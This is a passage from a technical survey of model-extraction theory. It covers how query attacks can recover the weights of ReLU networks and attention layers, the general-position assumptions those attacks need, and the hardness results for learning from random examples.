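| Daniely and Granot | Any number of ReLUs | Exact outputs | General position with margin γ | h·log(1/γ) + d·h | Exact |
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | Any number of ReLUs | Exact outputs | Only the size bounds R and B | Polynomial in d, h, R, B, 1/ε and log(1/δ) | Small mean squared error on Gaussian inputs |

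### Replacing a cluster with one or two units

Chen, Klivans and Meka first show that kinks rarely come close together by chance. They call two units (w, b) and (w′, b′) close if the sine of the angle between w and w′ is at most Δ in absolute value and

‖b·w′ − b′·w‖ ≤ α·‖w‖·‖w′‖.

Two units are close if their boundaries are nearly parallel and nearly in the same place, even if the units point in opposite directions. If two units are not close, their kinks on a random line are very likely to be separated by at least a distance that is proportional to Δ and polynomial in the other parameters. So when an attacker finds several kinks too near each other to tell apart, the units that produce them are almost certainly close.

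A cluster of similar units is simple when seen from a distance. All its boundaries nearly coincide. On one side, the units pointing that way are on and add up to a linear function. On the other side, the opposite units are on and add up to another. Two units placed back to back on a shared boundary can represent both functions:

a₊·ReLU(w·x + b) + a₋·ReLU(−w·x − b).

The attacker can obtain w and b from the jump across the whole cluster. Suppose the cluster is

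ReLU(x − 3) − ReLU(x − 3.005) + ReLU(x − 3.01).

The target is 0 before the cluster and x − 3.005 after it. Subtracting one from the other gives the single unit ReLU(x − 3.005), which matches the cluster everywhere except between 3 and 3.01, where it is off by at most 0.005.

If the jump across the cluster is close to zero, as with the bump, we can't reliably recover the direction of w from it. But the linear functions on the two sides are then nearly the same, so a single linear function can replace the whole cluster. In more than one dimension, slightly different boundaries grow farther apart away from the origin, so the replacement is less accurate there. Gaussian inputs rarely fall that far out, so the average error stays small.

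The algorithm does not need to identify the clusters. It has four steps:

1. Choose a random line and divide a long stretch of it into short intervals of equal length.
2. At the midpoint of each interval, measure the gradient and constant term of the local linear function.
3. Subtract the local functions of every pair of intervals, in both orders. Each difference supplies the weights and bias of a candidate unit. Discard candidates whose weights or biases are too large to have come from the target.
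4. Query the target on random Gaussian inputs, and use least squares to fit its outputs with a weighted sum of the candidates plus a linear function.

In the first toy network, the three local functions are 0, −x₁ − x₂ and x₁ − x₂ − 2. Their six differences include both true units in both orientations, so the algorithm need not determine which orientation is correct. The other two differences, x₁ − x₂ − 2 and its negative, come from the outer segments and mix the two units. Least squares can give them a weight of zero. Intervals that contain a kink also produce useless candidates, but every isolated unit and every cluster with a noticeable jump has a kink-free interval on each side. The proof only has to show that a good combination of candidates exists. The algorithm also limits the size of the fitted weights so that a good fit on the sampled inputs carries over to new ones.

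The copy may have many more units than the target, and the method is far too slow for practical use. The interval length in the proof is proportional to the 4.5th power of the desired root-mean-square error. For an error of 0.01, this factor alone is 10^−9, which implies more than a billion intervals and more than 10^17 pairs. An attacker facing an ordinary trained network would use bisection or the shortcut of Jagielski and colleagues, and would need this slow search only if kinks were hidden in clusters.

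### What the server has to accept and return

All the methods for ReLU networks assume that the server evaluates any real vector. An image classifier that accepts only 8-bit pixels cannot evaluate a point thousands of units from the origin, or two points that differ in the sixth decimal place. Daniely and Granot extend their result to servers that accept only non-negative inputs. The extended method has to search along every axis, because a boundary may not cross some of the axes within the permitted region, but the number of queries remains polynomial.

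Restricting inputs to bits is a much more serious obstacle to exact recovery. Like a halfspace, a single ReLU unit can output zero on every bit string except a secret one. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) is non-zero on only one three-bit string, 101. With real inputs, the attacker can query (2, 0, 0), where the output is 1. Three neighbouring queries then give the gradient (1, −1, 1), whose positive entries mark the 1s in the secret string.

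When the inputs are bits, checking whether two networks agree on every input can be hard even for an attacker who knows all their weights. Jagielski and colleagues prove this problem NP-hard using a bump made of three units, which all receive the same weighted sum of the input bits. They centre the bump on a target number T, so the network has a non-zero output on some string of bits only if a subset of the weights adds up to T. Checking whether the network always outputs 0 therefore solves the subset-sum problem.

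The outputs must also be precise, because the attack estimates slopes by dividing small differences in output by small distances. If the server rounds to three decimals, the difference between two outputs can be off by 0.001. With test points 0.01 apart, the estimated slope can be off by 0.1. Larger steps reduce this error but are more likely to cross another kink. Jagielski and colleagues acknowledge that perturbing the outputs or returning only labels defeats their attack. Precise probabilities, however, are as useful as raw scores, because the attacker can convert them into score differences, as with softmax regression. Each difference is a ReLU network with the same hidden units.

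How useful the copy is depends on the attacker's purpose. The copies made by Jagielski and colleagues were so nearly exact that every adversarial image designed to fool the copy also fooled the original. The theorem of Chen, Klivans and Meka does not guarantee this, because its copy can be wrong on inputs that are rare under a Gaussian distribution, and most real inputs, such as photographs, may be among them.

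## ReLU networks with two hidden layers: removing the first layer

A second hidden layer takes the outputs of the first as its inputs. With d inputs, d₁ units in the first layer and d₂ in the second, the network computes

h_i = ReLU(w_i·x + b_i) for i = 1, …, d₁,

f(x) = u₁·ReLU(v₁·h + c₁) + … + u_m·ReLU(v_m·h + c_m), with m = d₂,

where h is the list of first-layer outputs. First-layer units still switch on or off at flat boundaries. A second-layer unit switches where v_k·h + c_k = 0, and because h itself has kinks, this boundary changes direction when it crosses a first-layer boundary. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call such a surface a bent hyperplane. An attacker who finds a kink therefore doesn't know which layer caused it.

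### Four kinks from three units

Take a network with two inputs, h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₂) and

f = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ + 1) + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

The first of the two second-layer units is always on, and the other is on where h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. The other unit's boundary follows the line x₁ = 1 up to (1, 0), runs diagonally to (0, 1), and then continues left along x₂ = 1.

An attacker who searches along the line (t, 0.5 − t) finds four kinks:

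| Kink | Gradient before | Gradient after | Line suggested by the jump | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | x₂ = 1 | Second |
| (0, 0.5) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | x₁ = 0 | First |
| (0.5, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | x₂ = 0 | First |
| (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | x₁ = 1 | Second |

The attacker sees everything in this table except the last column. The gradient jumps by (1, 0) at both x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1, although only the first belongs to a first-layer unit. In general, the jump at a second-layer boundary is a weighted sum of the weight vectors of all first-layer units active there, so it isn't the weight vector of any one unit.

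### Daniely and Granot's algorithm

Daniely and Granot found a way to separate the two kinds of kink, which gave them a polynomial-time algorithm that exactly copies a large class of these networks. They call the networks three-layer because they count the output layer. The attacker recovers the first layer, learns to control its outputs, and then attacks the rest as a network with one hidden layer.

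The attacker first runs the search above, finding every kink along one line and using the gradients on either side to compute a candidate boundary for each. Every first-layer boundary crosses the line, so the candidates include all of them, along with flat pieces of second-layer boundaries.

Next, the attacker removes the second-layer pieces from the list of candidates. A first-layer boundary has a kink at every point, while a flat piece of a second-layer boundary ends where it meets a first-layer boundary and the second-layer boundary changes direction. For each candidate, the attacker therefore moves along the suggested line (or hyperplane, in higher dimensions) to the far side of every other candidate and checks whether there is still a kink. In the example, the line x₁ = 1 has a kink at (1, −0.5) but none at (1, 2), so it belongs to the second layer. The line x₁ = 0 still has a kink at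 (0, 2) and at (0, −1), so it stays on the list. The attacker shifts each test point randomly to avoid landing on another boundary by accident.

The remaining candidates give each first-layer unit's weights and bias up to a scale and a sign. The second layer can compensate for the scale, but the attacker must find the sign. With one hidden layer, choosing the wrong sign for a unit caused only a linear error, which the attacker could correct at the output. Here the error would pass through the second layer's ReLUs first. The attacker finds the sign much as Jagielski and colleagues did, by stepping off a unit's boundary in a direction that changes only that unit's input. A step from (0, 0.5), where f is 1.5, to (0.1, 0.5) raises the output to 1.6, while a step to (−0.1, 0.5) leaves it unchanged. The unit is therefore on when x₁ is positive.

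In the last step, the attacker chooses what the second layer receives. For any non-negative values h₁, …, h_{d₁}, the attacker solves the linear equations w_i·x + b_i = h_i for x and sends that x to the server. The answer is the top part's output on h. The top part is a network with one hidden layer, and Daniely and Granot's method for servers that accept only non-negative inputs recovers it. In the example, increasing h₁ from 0 with h₂ = 0 reveals a kink at h₁ = 1, where the gradient with respect to h jumps from (1, 1) to (2, 2). This gives the unit ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). Subtracting it leaves h₁ + h₂ + 1, and the copy is

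h₁ + h₂ + 1 + ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1).

No input reaches the kink of the always-on unit, so the copy replaces that unit with a linear term and still agrees with the original network on every input.

The second step takes the most queries. Along the search line, a second-layer unit can produce one kink in each of the d₁ + 1 stretches between first-layer kinks, so there are up to d₁ + d₂(d₁ + 1) candidates. With 50 units in the first layer and 200 in the second, that is up to 10,250 candidates and about 105 million pairs to test, with three queries each.

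### The conditions on the weights and widths

The theorem guarantees an exact copy using time and queries polynomial in d, d₁, d₂ and log(1/γ), where γ is again the margin by which the network is in general position. With two hidden layers, general position also requires a second-layer boundary to bend when it crosses a first-layer boundary. A unit such as ReLU(h₁ − 1), which depends on only one first-layer unit, violates this condition. It switches along the whole straight line x₁ = 1, so the test in the second step misclassifies it as a first-layer unit.

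As with one hidden layer, almost all networks are in general position, and adding a tiny amount of random noise to any network almost certainly gives it a usable margin. Daniely and Granot argue that training is unlikely to produce a network outside general position because it starts from random weights. They exclude methods such as pruning, which sets many weights to exactly zero.

The theorem also needs two conditions that can fail without any coincidence:

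- The first layer has at most as many units as the network has inputs (d₁ ≤ d). Random weight vectors are then linearly independent with probability 1, which the attacker needs both to find the signs and to control h.
- Raising or lowering any single first-layer output must always change the final output. Otherwise, parts of a first-layer boundary have no kink.

The second condition fails if some h turns off the entire second layer. Daniely and Granot show that this is unlikely when the second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first and has random weights. There are 2^d₂ possible on/off patterns for the second layer, but as h varies, at most (e·d₂/d₁)^(d₁+1) of them occur. If the weights and biases are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, every pattern has the same chance of occurring. The probability that the all-off pattern occurs is therefore at most

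(e·d₂/d₁)^(d₁+1) / 2^d₂.

For d₁ = 50 and d₂ = 175, this is below 0.2%. But trained weights are not independent, so the calculation doesn't show how often the condition holds after training.

### What a second layer can hide

Removing the always-on unit from the example leaves f = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1), which outputs 0 wherever h₁ + h₂ is below 1. The same search now finds only the kinks at (−0.5, 1) and (1, −0.5). Both belong to the second layer, so the attacker rejects them and concludes that the first layer has no units. A search along x₂ = 2 would have found the missing boundary x₁ = 0, so this particular network is still easy to copy by other means.

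Other networks hide their units much better, as the hidden-string networks of Jagielski and colleagues do. For a simple version with real inputs, let s be a secret string of d bits, and let

f(x) = ReLU(½ − |x₁ − s₁| − … − |x_d − s_d|).

Each absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs, |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), so the function needs 2d units in the first layer and one in the second, with every weight equal to 1 or −1. It is non-zero only when the sum of the absolute differences between x and s is below ½. Any two different bit strings are at least 1 apart by this measure, so a query can rule out at most one string, and an exact copy can again take 2^d − 1 queries.

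With one hidden layer, an attacker who could send real numbers found a hidden string in a few queries. A second layer removes that advantage, so no efficient algorithm can exactly copy every network with two hidden layers. Efficient exact copying therefore requires some restriction like those of Daniely and Granot. The example does not rule out efficient approximate copying.

Sometimes a weight has no effect on any input. Consider a network with one input x, where h₁ = ReLU(x), h₂ = ReLU(−x) and

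f = ReLU(h₂ − w·h₁ − 1).

If x is positive, h₂ is 0 and the second-layer unit is off for every w ≥ 0. If x is negative, h₁ is 0 and w is multiplied by nothing. The networks with w = 1 and w = 5 are therefore indistinguishable. Even the number of layers can be impossible to determine. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

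ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

with two hidden layers on the left and one on the right.

Either version is an exact copy, so this ambiguity doesn't protect the owner. But an algorithm for all networks can't rely on recovering the original weights. The ambiguity is also common. For 5,000 randomly initialized networks of each shape, Grigsby and colleagues estimated how many independent ways small changes to the weights could change the function. With three hidden layers and 15 units per layer, 66% of the networks reached the maximum, which suggests that they had no redundancy beyond reordering and rescaling units. With five hidden layers, only 5% did.

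Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, proved that some networks of almost every shape have no such redundancy. More precisely, if the input and every hidden layer have width at least two, there is an open set of weights (one that includes all sufficiently small changes to its members) that the function determines up to reordering and rescaling. They also constructed an open set of networks in which no unit is removable, yet the weights can vary continuously without changing the function. Their theorem gives conditions under which the outputs contain enough information to identify the weights, but not an efficient way to find them.

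### General networks and greater depth

For one hidden layer, Chen, Klivans and Meka could drop the general-position assumption by accepting a small average error on Gaussian inputs. Nobody has proved or ruled out a similar result that covers every network with two hidden layers. The hardness proofs of Chen and colleagues for chosen queries don't apply here because they need more layers.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) proves that a network with two hidden layers can compute exactly any function that a deeper ReLU network can, but this does not close the gap. Hardness for deep networks would carry over to two hidden layers if the conversion kept networks small, but the explicit construction can make them enormous. To compute the largest of n numbers, it combines n!·2^(n−2) building blocks, plus more for a remainder. That is about 929 million for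 ten numbers, whereas a network with four hidden layers can compute the same maximum with about 30 units. An efficient attack is allowed to take time polynomial in the size of its target, so hardness for the small deep network does not rule out an efficient attack on the huge shallow one.

Repeating Daniely and Granot's method is not enough to handle three hidden layers. After removing the first layer, the attacker can send only non-negative values to the second, which may limit the second layer's outputs. For instance, if its two units receive h₁ + h₂ and h₁ + 2h₂, they can never output 1 and 5 together, because h₁ would have to be −3. In such cases, the attacker can't freely choose the third layer's inputs. Practical attacks on deeper networks face a related problem. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports that current methods cannot recover some weights that affect the output, even when all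 the earlier layers are known perfectly.

Existing algorithms with guarantees for any depth are efficient only for very small networks, though these can have many inputs. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) gives an algorithm that uses random examples and takes time polynomial in the input dimension but exponential in the network's other parameters. *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (2023) gives one that uses queries and works even when no network fits the data perfectly, but its running time is still exponential in the layer widths and in 1/ε.

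*Beyond Overparameterization* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) proved that removing one layer at a time works at any fixed depth for a different kind of network. Its units compute z^k, for an even k of at least 4, instead of ReLU(z). The hidden layers must get narrower, all weights after the first layer must be non-negative, and further conditions keep the units distinguishable. The number of queries is polynomial in the layer widths and the desired accuracy, but the exponent grows with the square of the number of layers.

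Polynomials avoid both obstacles that ReLUs create. A polynomial's values in any small region determine it everywhere, so a unit that has no effect in one region has no effect anywhere. The attacker can also undo each power by taking roots, using complex numbers where no real root exists. The server accepts only real inputs, but because the whole network is a polynomial, the attacker can calculate its value at a complex input from several real queries. By contrast, a ReLU that is off outputs 0 whatever its input, so the attacker can't recover the input from the output.

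## Attention layers: exact recovery from chosen token sequences

The ReLU networks above take a fixed number of inputs. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, takes a sequence of any length, made up of vectors called tokens. An attacker can therefore choose the input's length as well as its contents. Control over the length helps a great deal in recovering attention layers, which the transformer uses to combine its tokens.

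The simplest attention layer has one head. It takes tokens x₁, …, x_N, each a vector of d numbers, and returns a single number. Its parameters are a d×d matrix W and a vector v of d numbers. If q is the last token, then token i gets the score x_i·Wq and the weight

a_i = e^(x_i·Wq) / (e^(x₁·Wq) + … + e^(x_N·Wq)),

and the output is

f = a₁(x₁·v) + … + a_N(x_N·v).

The weights are positive and sum to 1. W sets how strongly the last token attends to each token, and v sets what each token contributes.

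### One head: sequences of one and two tokens

In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) recover both parameters exactly with d + d² queries. When a sequence has only one token x, that token has weight 1, so the server returns x·v, and d such queries reveal v. The attacker then sends two tokens, q + u and q. Their scores differ by u·Wq, so the first token's weight is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u·Wq)). The server returns q·v plus this weight times u·v. Since the attacker knows v, they can solve for the weight and then for u·Wq, whose value gives a linear equation in the entries of W.

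Suppose v = (1, 2) and the attacker sends the tokens (1, 1) and (0, 1), so that u = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1). If the server returns 2.731, subtracting q·v = 2 and dividing by u·v = 1 gives a weight of 0.731. The score difference is log(0.731/0.269), or about 1, which is the entry of W in row 1, column 2. One query per entry recovers the whole matrix. If u·v is zero, the attacker adds another vector to u. The method fails only if v is zero, in which case the output is zero for every W.

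Like a single attention head, a ReLU network with one hidden layer of d units has a d×d matrix and a vector of parameters, but recovering them exactly needed assumptions such as general position. Every output of the ReLU network mixes all its hidden units, whereas a two-token query to the attention head involves only one unknown score difference.

The attacker often needs far fewer than d² queries. In practice W is the product of two smaller matrices, which limits its rank to some r. Bhattamishra and colleagues give r = 128 and d = 4,096 as typical sizes. At those sizes, W has almost 17 million entries but only about a million degrees of freedom. They show that a number of queries proportional to r·d is enough when u and q are random vectors. The attacker then solves a convex optimization problem to find the matrix with the smallest sum of singular values among all those that fit the answers.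 With high probability, this matrix is exactly W.

As with the probabilities of a logistic regression, small errors in the output cause the largest errors in the recovered scores when an attention weight is close to 0 or 1. Bhattamishra and colleagues avoid such weights by scaling down the tokens until every score difference lies between −½ and ½. In that range, an error in the weight grows by a factor of at most 5 when converted to a score difference. The attacker must know a bound on the size of W, and the non-zero entries of v must not be too small. The server's error can then be as large as an inverse polynomial in d and the desired accuracy. If no entry of v is close to zero, the sign of the output alone is enough. The attacker then finds the direction of v with one-token queries, as with a linear classifier, and each entry of W by bisecting on the scale of a two-token query.

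### Several heads: repeating a token

Real attention layers have many heads, each with its own W_h and v_h. In the scalar form, the server returns only the sum of their outputs, so the attacker can't tell from a two-token query how much each head contributed. Bhattamishra and colleagues could separate the heads only if the heads occupied mutually perpendicular subspaces that the attacker knew. Tokens chosen from one subspace then affect only one head.

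In August 2026, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, removed this assumption. Their attacker sends one token q + u followed by m copies of q, and varies m. For head h, let

r_h = e^(u·W_h q) and c_h = u·v_h.

The first token's weight in head h is r_h/(m + r_h), because it competes with m identical tokens. Subtracting the server's answer to the single token q leaves

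R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + … + c_H r_H/(m + r_H),

where H is the number of heads. This is a ratio of two polynomials in m, and each head contributes one factor, m + r_h, to the denominator.

A complete attack on two heads with d = 1 takes five queries. Let the hidden parameters be W₁ = 0.693 and v₁ = 3 for one head and W₂ = 1.386 and v₂ = −1 for the other, and take q = 1 and u = 1:

| Sequence | Server returns | R(m) |
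|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | – |
| 2, 1 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 2.833 | 0.833 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 2.629 | 0.629 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

With two heads, R(m) must have the form (Am + B)/(m² + Cm + D). Multiplying both sides by the denominator turns each of the last four rows into a linear equation in A, B, C and D. The solution is

R(m) = (2m + 16)/(m² + 6m + 8) = 6/(m + 2) − 4/(m + 4).

So the two values of r are 2 and 4, and their logarithms are the two hidden values of W. Dividing 6 by 2 and −4 by 4 gives the two values of v, 3 and −1.

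For H heads, 2H values of m are always enough. If two ratios of this form agreed at 2H points, cross-multiplying and subtracting would give a polynomial of degree at most 2H − 1 with 2H zeros. A polynomial of that degree with that many zeros must be the zero polynomial, so the two ratios are the same.

### Matching the heads

When d is larger than 1, the attacker repeats this procedure for d random choices of u and d random choices of q. Each pair (u, q) gives the numbers u·W_h q and u·v_h for every head, but not which head is which. Kim and Kim match the heads with further queries at sums of vectors, because (u₁ + u₂)·W_h q equals u₁·W_h q + u₂·W_h q for each head.

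Suppose the two heads give 0.1 and 0.4 at u₁, and 0.2 and 0.7 at u₂. If the values at u₁ + u₂ are 0.3 and 1.1, then 0.1 and 0.2 come from the same head. If they are 0.6 and 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7 come from the same head. With randomly chosen vectors, the probability that a wrong match also fits is zero. The attacker uses sums of two q's in the same way to link the remaining pairs, then solves a system of linear equations for each head.

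The attack uses d² pairs of original vectors, d − 1 pairs with a sum of u's and d(d − 1) pairs with a sum of q's, which makes 2d² − 1 in all. Each takes 2H queries. The attacker also needs the answer to each single token q, but has to query only the first one. The others follow from the sum of the v_h, which the attacker has recovered by then. The total is

2H(2d² − 1) + 1 = 4Hd² − 2H + 1.

The attacker can choose all the token sequences in advance, and none is longer than 2H + 1 tokens. For d = 128 and H = 8 heads, the attack takes 524,273 queries to recover 132,096 parameters, or about four queries per parameter. An attacker who knows only an upper bound on the number of heads can use that bound in place of H.

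The attacker cannot recover every detail of the original layer, but the missing details don't affect its output. For each head, the attacker recovers W_h but not the two smaller matrices multiplied to form it. Two heads with the same W act as one head whose v is the sum of theirs, and if that sum is zero, neither affects the output. Kim and Kim prove that the only other ambiguity is the order of the heads. Once such heads are merged or removed, two layers that agree on all sequences of three tokens have the same heads.

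### How precise the outputs must be

The attack on several heads is much more sensitive to errors than the attack on one, because heads with similar values of r are hard to tell apart. For example, with c = 1, the values of R(m) for two heads with r equal to 2 and 2.2 differ by at most about 0.0005 from those for two heads with r equal to 2.05 and 2.15, at m = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Kim and Kim prove that if the server's errors are small enough, the errors in the recovered parameters are at most a constant times as large. But the constant depends on the model and the chosen vectors, and it can be very large. In experiments on random models with d = 4 and four heads, the median amplification was about 10^15. A 64-bit floating-point number is precise to about 16 digits, so rounding alone can ruin the result.

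They tested this on 100 random models of each size, counting a run as successful if the error in every head's parameters was below 0.01:

| d | Heads | Parameters | Successes, 180-digit outputs | Successes, 64-bit outputs | 64-bit outputs, all single tokens queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 | 4 | 48 | 100 | 1 | 31 |
| 3 | 8 | 96 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 288 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

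The last column shows a version that queries every single token q instead of calculating the answers, which stops errors in v from spreading. The attacker's own calculations used 180 digits in all these runs, so the failures came from the rounded outputs. By contrast, Jagielski and colleagues' attack worked with 64-bit outputs on much larger ReLU networks.

No other algorithm can avoid the problem for every model. Kim and Kim consider two heads with d = 1, where one has W = a and v = 1, and the other has W = a + δ and v = −1. The heads almost cancel, so if every token is between −1 and 1, the output is never larger than δ, whatever a is. With δ = 10^−6 and errors of one in a million, a server could return 0 to every query whether a is 0 or 1, so the attacker can't recover a. The attacker can still copy the function on those inputs, since always returning 0 is accurate to one part in a million.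 The failures in the table are also errors in the weights, and some of those copies may still predict the server's outputs well.

### Adding a ReLU layer

In a transformer, a ReLU network processes the output of the attention layer. Bhattamishra and colleagues showed how to cancel the ReLU network's effect when it has one hidden layer and no biases. The attacker sends a sequence X and then −X, the same sequence with every token negated. The scores x_i·Wq don't change, because x_i and q both change sign, so the attention weights stay the same and the input to every ReLU unit changes sign. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the two outputs leaves a plain attention layer, which the attacker can recover with twice as many queries as before.

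The attack must still recover the ReLU network. With one head, a single-token query bypasses the attention, so any method for copying ReLU networks with one hidden layer completes the attack, provided it works without biases. With several heads, single-token queries reveal only the sum of the heads' contributions to each ReLU unit. Kim and Kim separate these contributions with repeated-token queries again, this time multiplying q by a large number T and dividing u by T, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. For large enough T, the sign of each unit's input depends only on q, and the even part of the output, the sum of the answers to X and −X, becomes a linear function of the unknown contributions.

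The attacker doesn't know how large T must be, so they increase it until two successive reconstructions agree. With probability one, this happens after finitely many queries and the resulting transformer matches the original on every input. But Kim and Kim do not prove a bound on the number of queries, so the attack is not efficient in the sense used for the other model classes. The attack also requires that no two ReLU units respond to single tokens in parallel directions, and that a certain weighted sum of those directions is different for every pattern of signs.

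### Learning attention from random examples

Learning attention is much harder when the learner can't choose the inputs. Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, studied a learner that sees random sequences of k tokens, each a d-dimensional vector of 1s and −1s, along with the layer's output vector for every token. The goal is a copy of the layer with small average error. Their algorithm takes time (dk)^O(H³), where H is the number of heads. This is polynomial for any fixed H but grows exponentially with H³. The algorithm needs many assumptions, including that the heads' matrices are not too similar and that H is at most roughly log d.

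The algorithm first estimates the sum of the matrices that correspond to v in this setting. It then searches random sequences for ones on which all the heads distribute their attention in nearly the same way. The output on such a sequence is close to a linear function of that sum, so the learner can recognize the sequence by linear regression and use it to narrow down the W_h. These sequences become exponentially rarer as the number of heads grows. An attacker who can choose the sequences doesn't need them, because repeating a token separates the heads directly.

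Chen and Li also show that, in the worst case, statistical query algorithms need either d^Ω(H) requests or extremely precise answers. If a variant of the learning with rounding problem is hard, no polynomial-time learner of any kind succeeds on layers with polynomially many heads. Both results hold even for sequences of only two tokens. The proofs combine heads so that the layer computes a parity or a rounded linear function of the input bits.

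These hard layers violate the assumptions of Chen and Li's own algorithm, so polynomial dependence on H may still be possible for the layers that the algorithm covers. Once equal heads are merged, the hard layers satisfy the conditions of Kim and Kim's theorem, so an attacker who can send longer sequences of real-valued tokens and receives exact outputs could recover them with polynomially many queries.

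### How far this is from a language model

None of these methods can recover a deployed language model. The theorems cover one layer, while language models stack dozens, with normalization steps and shortcuts between them. Users send text, and the model converts each word or fragment into one of a fixed list of vectors, so they can't send q + u or the sum of two tokens. Even copies of the same word usually don't act as identical tokens, because the model also encodes their positions. The server returns words or, at best, rounded probabilities, and even 64-bit outputs were too coarse for four heads and eight-dimensional tokens. Methods with guarantees for text queries rely on other structure, such as low rank in the model's predictions. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe their setting as somewhat simplified and without immediate implications.

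## ReLU networks that cannot be learned from random labelled examples

An attacker who has only a log of other people's requests and the server's answers must learn from random examples. They can't choose the inputs, so they can't follow a line to its next kink or repeat a token. In most of the results below, the inputs are Gaussian and the outputs are exact. The attacker succeeds if they produce a copy, in any form, with a small mean squared error on new inputs from the same distribution.

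Daniely and Vardi proved in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (2021) that ReLU networks with three hidden layers are hard to learn from random labelled examples. A year later, Chen and colleagues proved the same for two hidden layers. For one hidden layer with noiseless Gaussian examples, the known bounds rule out only certain kinds of algorithm.

### One hidden layer: networks that behave like parities

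Goel, Gollakota and colleagues (2020), in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent*, built networks that imitate parities on Gaussian inputs. The version for two input coordinates is

f = ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/√2) + ReLU((−x₁ − x₂)/√2) − ReLU((x₁ − x₂)/√2) − ReLU((x₂ − x₁)/√2).

This equals √2 times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, positive if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and negative otherwise. Changing the sign of either coordinate reverses the sign of the output, just as flipping a bit reverses a parity. The same pattern works for any even number k of coordinates and takes 2^k hidden units. Each choice of k coordinates out of n gives one such network.

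Any two of these networks are uncorrelated, meaning that the product of their outputs averages to 0. Some input coordinate affects the first network but not the second. Flipping that coordinate's sign flips the sign of the first output and leaves the second unchanged. The original and flipped inputs are equally likely, so their contributions to the average cancel.

Now suppose the attacker can only request correlations. For each request, the attacker picks a function g with mean square at most 1 and receives the average of g(x)·y to within a tolerance τ, where y is the network's output. If the networks are scaled to have mean square 1, the squares of their correlations with g sum to at most 1. At most 1/τ² of them therefore have a correlation larger than τ, and 0 is an acceptable answer for all the others. With n = 100 and k = 10, there are about 17 trillion networks, each with 1,024 hidden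 units. At τ = 0.001, an answer of 0 rules out at most a million of them, so the attacker may need about 17 million requests. For m hidden units, the number of requests grows as n^Ω(log m), which is more than polynomial.

Gradient descent on the squared error is an algorithm of this kind. If h is the copy being trained, the gradient of the average of (h(x) − y)² is the average of 2h(x)∇h(x) minus the average of 2y∇h(x). The first average does not involve the labels, and the second consists of correlations between the labels and functions of x. The bound therefore applies to any polynomial-size network the attacker trains this way. It does not cover stochastic gradient descent, which processes examples individually. Goel and colleagues cite a proof that stochastic gradient descent can imitate every polynomial-time learner, so an unconditional bound for it would prove that P and NP differ.

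General statistical query (SQ) algorithms can request more than correlations. Chen and colleagues describe an observation by Santosh Vempala and John Wilmes about finite classes in which any two functions almost never agree on an input. One query can measure how often the label matches the output of some function in the first half of the class. The answer is 1 if the target is in that half and 0 otherwise, so repeated halving finds the target. Evaluating such a query may take exponential time, but SQ bounds concern only the number of queries. Many classes of real-valued functions have this property of almost never agreeing, and most researchers expected that a general SQ bound for networks would require noisy outputs.

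### Local pseudorandom generators

To rule out every efficient algorithm, Daniely and Vardi had to assume that some problem is hard. They used a local pseudorandom generator, which stretches a secret string of n bits into a much longer string that looks random. The generator has a public list of random k-tuples of positions, where k stays constant as n grows. It computes each output bit by applying a fixed function P, the predicate, to the secret bits at the k positions in one tuple.

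One candidate for P takes the XOR (the parity) of the first few bits and the majority of the rest, then XORs the two results. Suppose the secret is 10110 and the tuple is (3, 5, 1, 2, 4), with two bits for the XOR and three for the majority. The secret bits at those positions are 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. The XOR of the first two is 1, and the majority of the other three is 1, so the output is 0.

Daniely and Vardi assume that for every s there is a predicate that produces n^s bits that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish from random ones with an advantage above one third. For n² bits, Benny Applebaum and Shachar Lovett conjectured that 10 bits in the XOR and 73 in the majority are enough. They proved that predicates of this type resist two broad families of attack, which include all attacks known at the time.

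This becomes a learning problem if each tuple is an input, its output bit is the label and the secret string is the hidden model. An attacker who could predict the labels of new tuples could distinguish the generator's output from random bits, because nobody can predict random bits correctly more than half the time.

A DNF formula can compute the labels. Each position in the tuple is encoded as a block of n bits, with a 0 at that position and 1s elsewhere. For every k-bit pattern on which P outputs 1, one term checks that the selected secret bits form that pattern. For example, to check that the first selected bit is 1, the term requires the first block to have a 1 at every position where the secret has a 0. With k = 83, the formula has 2^82 terms, but this number does not grow with n. A ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the same labels when its inputs are bits.

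### Turning Boolean examples into Gaussian ones

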